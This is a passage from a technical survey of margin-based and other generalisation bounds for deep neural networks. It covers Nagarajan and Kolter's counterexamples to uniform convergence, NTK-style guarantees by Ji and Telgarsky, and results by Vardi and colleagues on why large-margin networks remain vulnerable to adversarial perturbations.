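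How a norm changes with the amount of data also depends partly on the optimiser's implicit bias. Zhang and Louis compare this with linear regression with more weights than examples. There, the 1.5-norm of the weights changes steadily as the data set grows if training picks the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but levels off if training picks the exact fit with the smallest 1.5-norm. The optimisers also enlarge the weights at different rates after a network has fitted its data. In the ResNet-50, the path norm kept climbing under Adam but slowly declined under gradient descent with momentum.

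Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cause a more basic problem. Such a layer rescales its input to a standard spread, so multiplying the weights before it by 10 leaves every score unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that if all of a network's weights can be rescaled in this way, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives exactly the same predictions as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. After $t$ steps, however, the weights in the second run are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large, for some $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.9996$, they are about 22,000 times as large after 25,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST, lowering $\alpha$ raised the path norm by many orders of magnitude but hardly changed the test error.

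The 2017 theorem was not designed for networks with normalisation layers. In such a network, scaling up the weights can increase the theorem's normaliser without changing the output margin, so a naive calculation can make the normalised margin arbitrarily small. Zhu and colleagues cancel this rescaling by multiplying each layer's norm by the factor that the following normalisation layer applies. Some of the fragility may therefore come from careless measurement. Zhang and Louis reply to this objection that they also found reversals in measures that others had normalised or combined with margins.

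The measure they prefer doesn't look at the trained weights at all. It is a bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) for two classes, based on the probability $P$ that a network with random weights fits all $n$ training examples. If one draws a network at random from those that fit, then with high probability its test error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)<\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln n+\text{a constant}}{n-1},$$

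where the constant depends on the required confidence. If $n=10{,}000$ and $P=e^{-1000}$, the test error is below about 10%. For random labels, $P$ is rarely much larger than $2^{-n}$, which gives a limit of about 50% or worse, as it should. In practice the bound ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. A well-known PAC-Bayes measure, computed from the trained weights, gave nearly the same values for all three.

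Because $P$ depends only on the architecture and the data, this bound avoids the fragility of the path norm, but it cannot explain why one optimiser finds better networks than another. Zhang and Louis compute $P$ with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, which ignores how real networks learn new features of the data. Their results therefore suggest that a large part of generalisation is decided before training starts, but not that training makes no difference.

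### Networks chosen without gradient descent

If random weights that fit the data generalise well, the optimiser's preference for large margins may be unnecessary. Chiang and colleagues argued in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023) that one can explain generalisation without the implicit bias of gradient descent. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result of this kind for an extreme case, in which the weights of a ReLU network are chosen uniformly at random from all those between $-M$ and $M$ that fit the training data. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, but it does not favour large margins, small norms or anything else.

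Suppose the network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the correct answers. Then with high probability the error of the randomly chosen network is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. A network counts as wrong on a new input here if its output is off by more than a fixed tolerance.

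The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. A fixed network that is wrong on at least a share $t$ of new inputs fits $n$ independent training examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n$, which is less than $e^{-tn}$. So, averaged over training sets, the networks with an error of at least $t$ that still fit the data fill at most a fraction $e^{-tn}$ of the space.

The good networks fill much more of it. One can place the small network in $w$ units of each layer and give the other units such negative constants that the ReLU always switches them off. The weights leading out of a switched-off unit have no effect, so they can take any value. Of the roughly $W^2$ weights in a layer, only about $wW$ have to stay within narrow ranges. If each of these may use a fraction $1/q$ of its full range, the copies of the small network fill a fraction $q^{-wWD}$ of the space. They outweigh the bad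 networks as soon as

$$t>\frac{wWD\ln q}{n}.$$

The factor $d$ in the final bound comes from $\ln q$. A deeper small network may be more sensitive to changes in its weights, so the permitted ranges are narrower.

With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the large network has about ten million weights, but the bound without its logarithms is only $300{,}000/n$. This is much better than a bound that counts weights, but it is still vacuous for 50,000 images. The bound also gets worse as the network becomes wider, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often generalise better. The result also covers wrong labels, but if a share $\epsilon$ of the training labels is wrong, the bound is of the order of $W\epsilon$, which for $W=1{,}000$ is informative only when far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

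The theorem removes the optimiser from the explanation but doesn't control for the margin. In the version for classification, a network fits an example if the correct class has the highest score, even by a tiny amount. Randomly chosen networks might have larger or smaller normalised margins than trained ones, and the proof holds either way. It does require that the small network still work after slight changes to its weights, and a classifier needs some margin on the training examples to tolerate such changes. The PAC-Bayes version of the 2017 theorem uses the margin for the same purpose. Here, however, the margin is required of the small network hidden in the architecture, and Madhow and Wang never measure the margin of the network that is finally chosen.

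## Margin bounds that grow while test error falls

More training data usually lowers a network's test error, and a bound that explains generalisation should fall with it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that margin bounds can rise instead. They also constructed problems in which every uniform convergence bound must fail to explain generalisation.

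### The MNIST experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes $n$. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. With this stopping rule, the margin term of the 2017 bound at a threshold of 10 is at most about 1% for every network, so the networks can be compared by the complexity term alone.

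The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. Over the same range, the Euclidean distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The complexity terms of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, computed with the initial weights as reference matrices and without logarithmic factors, both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the test error by 63% and made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

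The normalised margin also moved in the wrong direction. The stopping rule holds the low output margins near 10 while the product of the spectral norms grows like $n$, so their ratio shrinks like $1/n$. Because the complexity term also contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, the bound can still fall as the normalised margin shrinks, but only if the margin shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

Raising the margin threshold does not solve the problem. With the threshold at the median training margin, half the training examples count as failures, which adds 0.5 to the bound, and the complexity terms still grow like $n^{0.48}$. Measuring distances from a better centre than the initial weights does not help much either, because two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples end up far apart, and the distance between them grows with $n$ in a similar way.

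The result does depend on the training settings. The table gives the exponent of $n$ for three of them.

| Network and batch size | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 1,024 units, batches of 1 | −0.43 | +0.68 |
| The same with batches of 32 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.066 |

Margin bounds don't always rise with more data. With batches of 32, a more common choice, they fall, though only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. But their dependence on batch size is also a problem. With 16,384 training examples, going from large batches to small ones raised the bounds about a hundredfold and slightly lowered the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the complexity measured by the bounds but does little harm on new data.

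### A classifier that fails on its own reversed training set

They then asked whether better norms could repair the bounds or whether uniform convergence itself was the problem. An artificial example shows how uniform convergence can fail. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution centred at zero, and the learner returns a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the negatives of its training points. Its test error is zero, because a new input has zero probability of equalling one of those points. Yet the negated training set is as likely a sample as the original, and the classifier's error on it is 100%.

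Their main construction replaces this learner with an ordinary linear classifier. Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $x_2$ has $D$ independent normal coordinates, each with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is close to 32. Starting from zero, the classifier takes one gradient step of size 1 per training example to increase $y\,(w\cdot x)$. This gives

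$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the output margin of every example. How much the noise contributes depends on whether that noise was in the training data. With $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the typical values are as follows.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
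| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with $x_2$ reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets all the training examples right and misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new ones. Replacing $x_2$ with $-x_2$ in every training example, while keeping the labels, makes the classifier get them all wrong. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this reversed set $S'$ is as likely to be drawn as the original training set $S$.

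### Why every two-sided bound is vacuous there

A uniform convergence bound may ignore a share $\delta$ of all possible samples. For the remaining "typical" samples, it must be at least as large as the difference between test error and sample error for every classifier in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from typical samples. The bound must still hold for every pairing of such a classifier with a typical sample, including samples the classifier was not trained on.

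Now draw a training set $S$ at random. Four things could spoil the argument:

- $S$ is not typical, which has probability at most $\delta$.
- $S'$ is not typical, which also has probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
- The classifier learned from $S$ has a test error above some small $\varepsilon$, again with probability at most $\delta$.
- The classifier gets some point of $S'$ right, with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

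With $\delta=0.1$ these probabilities add up to less than 0.37, so at least 63% of training sets avoid all four. For any of these training sets, the classifier has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ but an error of 1 on a typical sample, so the bound must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. The bound can't exclude $S'$ as an unlucky sample, because it has to use the same list of unlucky samples for all classifiers, and almost every sample is the reversed training set of some classifier.

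The theorem holds for $\delta$ below $1/4$ when $D$ is at least of the order of $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds whose value depends on each classifier's weights, as in the 2017 theorem, and to every choice of margin threshold. They also give a version for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which the number of noise dimensions only has to grow like $\ln n$.

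The classical margin bound from Sutherland's notes fails here, as expected. The unnormalised margin on the training set is 36 and the weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, so the geometric margin $\rho$ is $36/(6\sqrt n)=6/\sqrt n$. The inputs have length $R\approx5.7$, so the bound $4R/(\rho\sqrt n)$ is about 3.8 for every $n$. Most of the training margin comes from memorised noise, so the unnormalised margin drops from 36 to about 4 on new examples.

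Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that inflated training margins are at most a small part of why the bounds rise on MNIST, because the gap between the average training margin and the average test margin on that dataset shrinks like $n^{-0.33}$. Their proof does not rely on inflated margins.

The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between test and training error in both directions. A guarantee only needs to limit how far test error can exceed training error. The classifier does worse on $S'$ than on new data, and a purely one-sided bound would not have to account for that gap. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions and that making them one-sided is far from trivial. They also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one direction, fail in the same examples. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence could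 work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Two spheres

Real data may not have dimensions of pure noise, as the linear example does, so Nagarajan and Kolter tested a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained the network on $n$ points, with $n$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, in batches of 64, again until 99% of the points had an output margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.5}$.

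They then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and swapped its label to match its new position. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Both classes are uniform on their spheres, so the moved set has the same distribution as a fresh sample. The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case, except that the network's failure on the moved set is measured rather than proven.

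Pictures of the decision boundary suggest the reason. Near a training point, the boundary bulges past the other sphere, so the network misclassifies the nearest point on that sphere. Between two random test points, the boundary is irregular but usually stays between the spheres. The bulges occupy so little of the space that new points rarely fall into them.

The counterexample depends on the experiment's settings. It disappears when the outer sphere has radius 2, because the network then classifies both the test points and the moved points perfectly. It also requires a network that is large enough relative to the number of training points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many microscopic irregularities, but the experiment supports this only for one artificial task.

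The points in these constructions resemble adversarial examples in that someone has to construct them deliberately, using the training data, and random sampling almost never finds them. But neither construction produces adversarial examples in the usual sense of a small change that leaves the correct label intact. On the spheres, the change is small, with a length of 0.1, but the correct label changes and the network wrongly keeps its old answer. The network is too insensitive to this change, whereas an adversarial example exploits too much sensitivity. In the linear problem, the correct label stays the same, but reversing the noise moves an input by about 11.3, twice the input's length.

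The linear classifier has real adversarial examples, though the proof does not depend on them. With $n=1{,}000$, a typical new example with an output margin of 4 lies $4/(6\sqrt{1{,}000})\approx0.02$ from the boundary, or about 0.4% of the input's length. Moving the input slightly farther than that along the weight vector flips the prediction but leaves most of the signal in place.

### A defence by way of a stand-in

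One response is to apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned predictor $h$ with a surrogate $Q$, a theoretical stand-in that nobody needs to train. Writing $R$ for the error on new data and $\widehat R$ for the training error, they split the expected generalisation gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(h)-\widehat R(h)]=\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\widehat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\widehat R(Q)-\widehat R(h)].$$

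Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. A good surrogate may fit the training data worse than $h$ does, as long as it belongs to a class simple enough for training and test error to stay close.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, an obvious surrogate keeps $w_1$ and sets $w_2$ to zero. This surrogate is the same for every training set and never makes a mistake, so the second and third parts are zero. The first part is the test error that the noise weights cause, about 0.00004 in the numerical example. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this modification and objected that a bound for the modified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one generalises. They are right that uniform convergence does not bound the first part. Bounding it in this example takes a separate calculation, which uses the fact that the noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to $w_2$.

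Negrea and colleagues analyse a less obvious case, linear regression with more dimensions than examples. The learned predictor is the exact fit with the smallest weights, so its training error is zero. Under suitable conditions, its squared error on new data approaches $\sigma^2$, the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest possible value. The generalisation gap is then about $\sigma^2$. They prove that for any class containing the learned predictor with probability above $2/3$, the uniform bound exceeds $1.5\,\sigma^2$ for arbitrarily large training sets, so it cannot converge to the true gap.

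The surrogate here is the predictor that exactly fits the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Its training error on the real, noisy labels is about $\sigma^2$, and so is its error on new data. The gap between these two errors therefore vanishes, and uniform convergence can prove this. Almost all of the original gap of $\sigma^2$ comes from the third part, the training error that the learned predictor avoids by fitting the noise.

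The paper also gives a general way to construct the surrogate, as what the algorithm would learn on average if one redrew some of the randomness in the training data. In an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training set is enough to restore uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues say their method divides generalisation into a portion that uniform convergence explains and a portion that it does not. This claim is more modest than the title suggests, and the method does not fix the 2017 bound for the network that training produces.

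### Margins at every layer

Wei and Ma kept uniform convergence but changed the margin, in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin* (2019). Their definition allows a disturbance at every layer, not just at the input. Let $f_1,\dots,f_L$ be the layers, set $h_0=x$, and add a disturbance $\delta_i$ to each layer's output, scaled by the length of that layer's input:

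$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|.$$

The all-layer margin of a correctly classified example is the smallest $\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2+\dots+\|\delta_L\|^2}$ among perturbations that make the final output $h_L$ give the wrong class. For networks with no training errors, the bound on test error depends on the average of $1/(\text{all-layer margin})^2$ over the training set. It also depends on the sum of the layers' complexities rather than their product.

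The product of spectral norms disappears from the bound because the all-layer margin measures how much the later layers actually magnify a disturbance near the training data. For example, suppose a network has $L$ linear layers, with $L$ even, acting on two coordinates. Odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and even layers do the opposite, so each pair cancels out. The sign of the first output coordinate determines the class. The product of the spectral norms is $2^L$, although the network leaves its input unchanged. For the input $(1,0)$, the output margin divided by this product is about 0.001 with ten layers and about $10^{-30}$ with a hundred. The all-layer margin is at least $1/(6\sqrt L)$, which is about 0.05 with ten layers and about 0.017 with a hundred.

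Such cancellation is not guaranteed in real networks. If the layers magnify disturbances near the data, the all-layer margin may still shrink exponentially with depth. It is also hard to compute exactly, so Wei and Ma bound it using the network's derivatives and the lengths of its hidden-layer outputs at the training points. The resulting generalisation bound is still vacuous for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, since with a single linear layer the all-layer margin is just the output margin divided by the length of the input.

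### A separate complexity for each network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the idea of one complexity for a whole class. They start from a prior distribution $\pi$ over networks, as in PAC-Bayes theory. The complexity of a network $f$, its pointwise dimension at scale $\epsilon$, is

$$\ln\frac1{\pi(B(f,\epsilon))},$$

where $B(f,\epsilon)$ is the set of networks that behave like $f$ to within $\epsilon$. If a millionth of the distribution behaves like $f$, the complexity is 13.8. The generalisation gap is then at most of the order of $\epsilon$ plus the square root of this complexity divided by $n$. The guarantee holds for all networks at once, but each gets its own value.

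For fully connected networks they estimate the complexity from the features, meaning the outputs of each layer. In simplified form, ignoring constants and logarithms, the result is

$$\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. Neither a product of norms nor a margin appears in this formula.

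For 50,000 examples and five layers of 1,000 units, the formula gives 0.45 if every $r_l$ is 1, and reaches 1 if every $r_l$ is 5. The bound is therefore informative only if the features are extremely compressed. Li and Xu report that in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension of most layers falls to nearly zero. In their experiments, larger networks also had lower overall complexity, which would fit the observation that larger networks often generalise better.

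However, the version of the bound that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions depends partly on the unknown distribution of the data. To compute the bound from the training set alone, we have to assume that the important directions of the features in the sample match those in the whole population, up to a given resolution. Li and Xu call verifying this condition a substantive open problem.

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument doesn't automatically rule out such a bound, because the bound's value depends on the sample as well as the network. But the bound still isn't useful in their example. With 1,000 training points and a million noise dimensions, the inputs vary about equally in roughly 1,000 directions, and the simplified formula gives about 1,000.

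### Following the algorithm instead

Telgarsky has also worked on a different approach, which assumes a margin in the data and then follows the training algorithm step by step. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $W$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt W}\sum_{s=1}^W a_s\,\max(0,\,w_s\cdot x).$$

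The inputs have length 1. The output weights $a_s$ are fixed random signs, and training changes only the hidden weights $w_s$, which start as standard normal vectors. While the hidden weights stay close to their starting values, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to those weights at initialisation. The theory of this regime is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

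The margin assumption concerns these initial features. It requires a rule $v$ that assigns a vector $v(z)$, of length at most 1, to every possible starting vector $z$ of a hidden unit, such that

$$y\;\mathbb E_z\big[\,v(z)\cdot x\;\mathbf 1\{z\cdot x>0\}\,\big]\ge\gamma$$

for practically every labelled input $(x,y)$ that can occur. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{z\cdot x>0\}$ is 1 if the unit is active on $x$ and 0 otherwise. One can read $v(z)$ as advice to a unit about which way to move. If all units follow the advice, the score moves towards the correct side on every input, at a rate of at least $\gamma$. When a linear classifier separates the data with geometric margin $\gamma_0$, the assumption holds with $\gamma=\gamma_0/2$.

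The proof resembles the perceptron theorem. Let $\theta_t$ be the hidden weights after $t$ steps, $\bar\theta$ the reference weights that result from following the advice for a suitable distance, and $\eta\le1$ the step size. Then

$$\eta\,\widehat{\mathcal L}(\theta_t)\le\|\theta_t-\bar\theta\|^2-\|\theta_{t+1}-\bar\theta\|^2+2\eta\,\widehat{\mathcal L}_t(\bar\theta).$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ is the training loss, and $\widehat{\mathcal L}_t(\bar\theta)$ is the loss of the reference weights when the features are those of step $t$. The margin makes this last term tiny, so every step at which the training loss is noticeable brings the weights closer to $\bar\theta$. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of such steps, just as the perceptron theorem limits the number of corrections.

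For gradient descent on a fixed training set, a test error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2)$ examples and $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ steps, up to logarithms. The width must be of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(n/\delta)+\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^8}.$$

Earlier results required a width that grew like a power of $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ or $1/\delta$, so logarithmic growth is a large improvement. The required width still depends heavily on the margin. With $\gamma=0.1$, 50,000 examples, $\delta=0.01$ and a training-loss target of 0.1, the theorem's constants give a width of about $6\times10^{14}$ hidden units.

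This assumption distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the existence of a margin on the training set does not. Ji and Telgarsky prove that if the labels are random, then with probability 0.9 the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$, or 0.001 for 50,000 examples. The theorem then requires far more than $n$ examples, so it correctly gives no guarantee. The assumption also excludes label noise, the reason early stopping was preferable in the analysis by Wu and colleagues.

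### Networks whose weights move further

Ji and Telgarsky's analysis requires the weights to stay close to their initial values, so that the initial features still describe the network well. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) relaxes this requirement. Training now changes both layers, and the weights may move a distance of order $\sqrt W$, whereas NTK proofs allow only a constant distance. A single gradient step can take the weights out of the NTK regime. "Low-rotation" means that the weight vectors change a lot in length but little in direction, so training mostly amplifies useful features that were already present.

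For stochastic gradient descent on $t$ fresh examples, the best network along the way has a test error of at most

$$\frac{8\ln(1/\delta)}t+\frac{2560}{t\,\gamma^2},$$

provided that the width is at least $(64\ln(t/\delta)/\gamma)^2$. The required width now grows like $1/\gamma^2$ instead of $1/\gamma^8$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a test error of 10% needs about 2.6 million examples and 150 million hidden units. These numbers are still far from practice, and they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the 2022 paper defines the margin for the features of both layers.

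For gradient flow, Telgarsky proves that the smoothed normalised margin reaches at least $\gamma^2/4096$ and never falls below it again. Lyu and Li had shown only that this margin does not decrease once the loss is low enough, so it could still have stayed tiny. Telgarsky's bound also rules out some of the poor end points that Vardi and colleagues had warned about. In one arrangement of two narrow clusters, a linear predictor satisfies the KKT conditions with a small margin, but gradient flow on a sufficiently wide network ends with a larger one.

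The margin for the initial features can be smaller than the largest margin a network can achieve. Suppose the label is the product of two of the input's $d$ coordinates. The margin for the initial features is then of order $1/d$, and the stochastic gradient result needs about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples, which is the best possible with fixed features of this kind. The largest margin over all two-layer networks is at least of order $1/\sqrt d$, which would reduce the requirement to $d/\varepsilon$. Telgarsky proves that gradient flow gets within a factor of four of this larger margin, but only for exponentially wide networks whose hidden weight vectors cannot rotate. For $d=20$, the theorem requires more than $10^{34}$ units.

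These guarantees differ in how they get from the training data to new data. The table leaves out logarithms.

| Result | Examples for test error $\varepsilon$ | Width | Uniform convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/\gamma^8$ | Yes |
| Ji and Telgarsky, stochastic gradient descent | $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ | $1/\gamma^8$ | No |
| Telgarsky, stochastic gradient descent | $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ | $1/\gamma^2$ | No |
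| Telgarsky, gradient flow | $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon)$ | $1/\gamma^2$ | Yes |

Both results for a fixed training set use Rademacher complexity. Ji and Telgarsky apply it to the small region of weights that gradient descent can reach, and Telgarsky applies it to all networks with a given normalised margin. At one moment of the gradient flow, the number of examples he requires falls to $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$.

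The stochastic results do not require a class of networks. Each example is new when the algorithm encounters it, so the current network's performance on it is an unbiased estimate of that network's performance on new data. The perceptron argument bounds the total loss on these examples, and Ji and Telgarsky use a standard inequality for sums of such estimates to turn this into a bound on the average test error.

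This works only for a single pass through the data. On a second pass, the network has already adapted to each example, so its performance no longer estimates the test error. The guarantees therefore do not cover networks trained repeatedly on the same images until they fit them all, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

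## Why a network can have a large margin and still be fooled by small changes

All the guarantees so far concern new examples drawn at random. Bartlett and colleagues discussed deliberately altered inputs only in the open problems at the end of their 2017 paper. They remarked that the margin is how far an input has to move before the network changes its answer, so adversarial noise should disturb low-margin inputs more easily. This is true of input margins, but their theorem and plots use output margins, and a nonlinear network can have a large output margin and a small input margin for the same input.

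### The noise test

They supported the remark with a small test on CIFAR-10. Adding uniform random noise at a scale of 0.15 to the 100 images with the lowest margins flipped 5.86% of the labels. The same noise flipped 0.04% of the labels on high-margin images. So within one network, the output margin helps to identify the inputs whose labels random noise will flip.

However, an image that random noise almost never disturbs can still have an adversarial example very close by, because an attacker chooses the direction of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the noise changes each of them by a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15, its total length is about 4.8, but its component along any one direction is typically only 0.087. If the boundary near an image is flat, a flip rate of 0.04% means that the image lies about 0.29 from the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction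 has to move the image only that far, about a sixteenth of the length of the noise. Such a change typically alters each value by 0.005, or little more than one of a pixel's 256 steps if the values run from 0 to 1.

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether their bounds could suggest a defence against adversarial examples, and left the question open.

### A hundred perpendicular inputs

A small example, rescaled from one in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), shows how the two kinds of margin can differ. There are 100 inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1. Input $i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so every input has length 1, and any two are perpendicular and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart.

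The largest-margin linear classifier is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{100}y_i\,x_i .$$

Every training example has an output margin of 1. Since $w$ has 100 entries of +1 or −1, its length is 10, and the input margin is $1/10=0.1$. An attacker can reach the boundary by shifting every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the output margin. Each shift changes the score by 0.01, so the 100 shifts together reduce the output margin to 0. No linear classifier through the origin has a larger input margin on these inputs.

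A ReLU network can have a much larger input margin. One such network has a hidden unit for each training input, and unit $i$ outputs $2x_i-1$ when coordinate $i$ exceeds ½ and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by the label of the corresponding training input and adds the results. Exactly one unit is active on each training input, and the output margin is again 1. A change shorter than 0.5 can't switch that unit off or switch any other unit on, so the input margin is at least 0.5.

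However, this robust network needs large weights. If we remove the thresholds, so that unit $i$ outputs $x_i$ whenever $x_i$ is positive, all the output margins stay at 1 and the weights can be smaller. They can be smaller still if one unit handles all the positive inputs and another handles all the negative ones. The table compares the three networks. The squared norm includes all weights and thresholds, with the scale divided between the layers to make the norm as small as possible, and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant.

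| Network | Squared norm | Output margin ÷ squared norm | Output margin ÷ $K$ | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units with thresholds | 447 | 0.002 | 0.05 | at least 0.5 |
| 100 units without thresholds | 200 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 merged units | 28 | 0.035 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training enlarges the normalised margin, shown in the third column. The two merged units have a normalised margin about 16 times as large as the robust network's, but an input margin at most a fifth as large. The robust network also ranks last when the margin is divided by $K$. Its slope is steepest where all 100 units are active, far from every training input, so the Lipschitz inequality guarantees only a tenth of its actual input margin.

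The difference comes from the thresholds. Without them, every training input sits exactly at the point where the other 99 units switch on, so a tiny change can activate dozens of them.

### Every solution of the margin conditions

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that training cannot avoid such networks for some data sets. Gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network converges in direction to a solution of the KKT conditions of the margin problem, and under their assumptions an attacker can fool every such solution with a small change.

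The training set has $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and each class makes up at least a share $c$ of it. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the theorem requires

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

There is then a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$, that fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example turns the output from +1 to −1 or below, and adding it to any negative example does the reverse. The length of $z$ is at most of the order of

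$$\frac1c\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

so as a share of the input's length it shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, as in the linear example. Yet if no inner product exceeds a fixed fraction $a<1$ of $d$, there is also a network of width $m$ that classifies every example correctly and withstands changes of up to $(1-a)/4$ of the input's length.

The proof uses the form that the KKT conditions impose on the weights. If hidden unit $j$ has output weight $v_j$, its incoming weights are

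$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the unit is active on $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between at the threshold. Units with a positive output weight therefore point towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones, and units with a negative output weight do the opposite. The limit on $m$ ensures that the overlaps between different inputs are too small to upset this pattern. Moving a positive example against $\sum_iy_ix_i$ then never raises the input to a positive unit and never lowers the input to a negative one. Some negative units may be inactive at first, so the first part of the movement brings them up to their thresholds. The rest raises their combined output enough to reverse the sign.

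The theorem holds for any network width and any starting weights, as long as the training loss reaches zero. Since $z$ depends only on the data, the same change fools every network that gradient flow might reach. This matches what is known about real adversarial examples, where one change often fools a network on many images and a change found for one network often fools another.

The theorem applies only to small training sets. In 100 dimensions, it covers at most 33 perpendicular inputs. For random inputs, $m$ can grow only roughly like $\sqrt d$, and at that size the fooling change is of order $d^{1/4}$ instead of $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. CIFAR-10 has far more examples than the theorem allows, with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. Vardi and colleagues give a second version that restricts only the examples that attain the smallest margin, but nobody can check that condition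 before training.

Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 31,600 for $d = 1{,}000$). To get close to the limit, they kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples then had output margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single change much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, these experiments aren't evidence about networks that generalise.

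### Networks that generalise and are still easy to fool

That gap closed a year later. Bartlett, a co-author of the 2017 theorem, joined Vardi and others for Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come in $k$ clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and each input is a centre plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in every coordinate. The precise condition is

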